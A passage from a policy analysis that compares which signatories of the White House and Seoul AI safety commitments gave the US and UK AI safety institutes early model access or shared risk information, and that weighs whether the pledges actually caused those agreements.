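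The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause under certain conditions. Those commitments relate to the Seoul promise to hold back models that are too risky. A government that learns of an intolerable risk through early access might therefore be less able to rely on the company to hold the model back.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* comes closer to covering the Seoul clause on sharing with trusted actors, but it grades companies' written plans rather than what they have told governments.

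### The main signatories compared

The White House and Seoul commitments each had 16 signatories by the end of 2024, counting only Seoul's original signatories. Only nine companies made both commitments. The table leaves out the Bletchley testing plan because no text of the companies' promises there has been published. "None known" means there seems to be no public evidence, so a company may have shared something in confidence.

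| Company | Pledges | Institute with access by the end of 2024 | Added by late 2026 | Evidence of sharing beyond access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | White House, Seoul | US and UK | Renegotiated US agreement; UK memorandum; more tests by both institutes | Internal material on safeguards for the UK institute; reported briefing of the US government on the Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic | White House, Seoul | US and UK | Renegotiated US agreement; more tests by both, but no UK test of Mythos 5.1 before release | Known weaknesses and reports on safeguards for both institutes |
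| Google | White House, Seoul | UK | US agreement; UK research memorandum | None known |
| Microsoft | White House, Seoul | None known | US agreement; UK agreement reported by CEPA | None known |
| Meta | White House, Seoul | None known | Talks with the US, but no announced agreement | None known |
| Amazon | White House, Seoul | None known | None known | None known |
| xAI | Seoul only | None known | US agreement | None known |
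| Cohere, IBM, Inflection | White House, Seoul | None known | None known | None known |
| Adobe, Apple, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | White House | None known | None known | None known |
| G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Seoul only | None known | None known | None known |

Between 2024 and 2026, early model access spread much more than documented sharing of risk information did. Google, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements with the US institute, but there is no known example of any of them handing over its own findings. Their agreements are fairly new, though, and the examples from OpenAI and Anthropic became public only a year after those companies had signed.

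Several companies near the bottom of the table may have had little to share. Wang and her colleagues criticise the White House for applying the same commitments to companies with very different businesses. Palantir, for example, doesn't seem to develop frontier models. It could still learn something useful about how its customers misuse AI, but the US institute would have little reason to ask it for early access to a model.

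xAI made only the Seoul commitments, so the information pledge in commitment 2 does not apply to it. Its 2026 agreement is with the United States, the right government under the Seoul recommendation on trusted actors. To follow that recommendation, however, xAI would need to share unpublished details as well as allow tests.

Seven of the original Seoul signatories have home governments other than the US and UK. Cohere is Canadian, Mistral is French, Zhipu is Chinese, Naver and Samsung are South Korean, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates. Mistral could follow the Seoul text by briefing the French government without contacting the US or UK institute. The table can't show whether it has done so.

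### Did the pledges lead to the agreements?

A company that promises to share information and later lets a government test its models may be acting on the promise, or it may have wanted the tests anyway. The timing fits the first explanation, since the White House commitments came about a year before the first US agreements. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) describes the executive order as having "built on" the voluntary commitments. NIST later described the agreements as building on both the order and the commitments.

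This is good evidence that the commitments helped officials create the policy under which the agreements were made, but weaker evidence about the companies' motives. The administration had secured the commitments itself, so it had good reason to credit them with later successes.

Some companies also seem to have been willing to give governments early access before they made any of these pledges. A month before the White House commitments, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the UK early or priority access, so those commitments can't have prompted the offer.

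Only two of the 16 companies that made the White House commitments had an agreement with the US institute by the end of 2024, and only four did by late 2026, so the commitments were not enough to produce one. They were not necessary either, since xAI signed an agreement without having made them. All five companies with US agreements had made the Seoul commitments, but so had Meta and Amazon, which had no US agreement.

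The companies with agreements are all American, and most of them compete to build the most capable models. The US institute has the most reason to test such models, and their developers have the most to gain from its expertise and goodwill. These incentives probably explain who signed better than the pledges do. Meta, the main exception, had made both pledges and was building advanced models but had no announced agreement.

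Wang and her colleagues found a similar pattern across all eight commitments. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that joined that September averaged about 43% or 45%, depending on the version of the study. The first group had slightly more time, but every company had at least 15 months. The researchers suspect that the first seven already worked in ways that suited the commitments. If so, a high score may mostly reflect the kind of company that signed.

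Government pressure may also have led to the agreements, whether through California's proposed AI rules in 2024 or the administration's emails to Meta in 2026. The White House commitments are less likely to have led to the newer agreements than to the first two, because NIST no longer mentioned those commitments in 2026.

The pledges still have some use. Outsiders can hold companies to them, as the British parliamentarians did when they complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google then disclosed when the UK institute had received the model, information it might otherwise have withheld. The pledges may also have made it harder for a willing company to back out later, although other pressures can outweigh them, as when Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the UK.

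The commitments most likely made the first agreements easier to reach, but OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have accepted some government testing without them. The case that the commitments affected what information the companies actually shared is weaker still. In their 2025 accounts, both companies describe sharing internal material as a way to make the tests more useful, which would have been reason enough even if they had promised nothing.

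Wang and her colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments next to the actions it has taken. Readers can use the page to check what Anthropic says it did, but to judge whether a commitment changed anything, they would also need to know what the company was already doing or planning when it made it.
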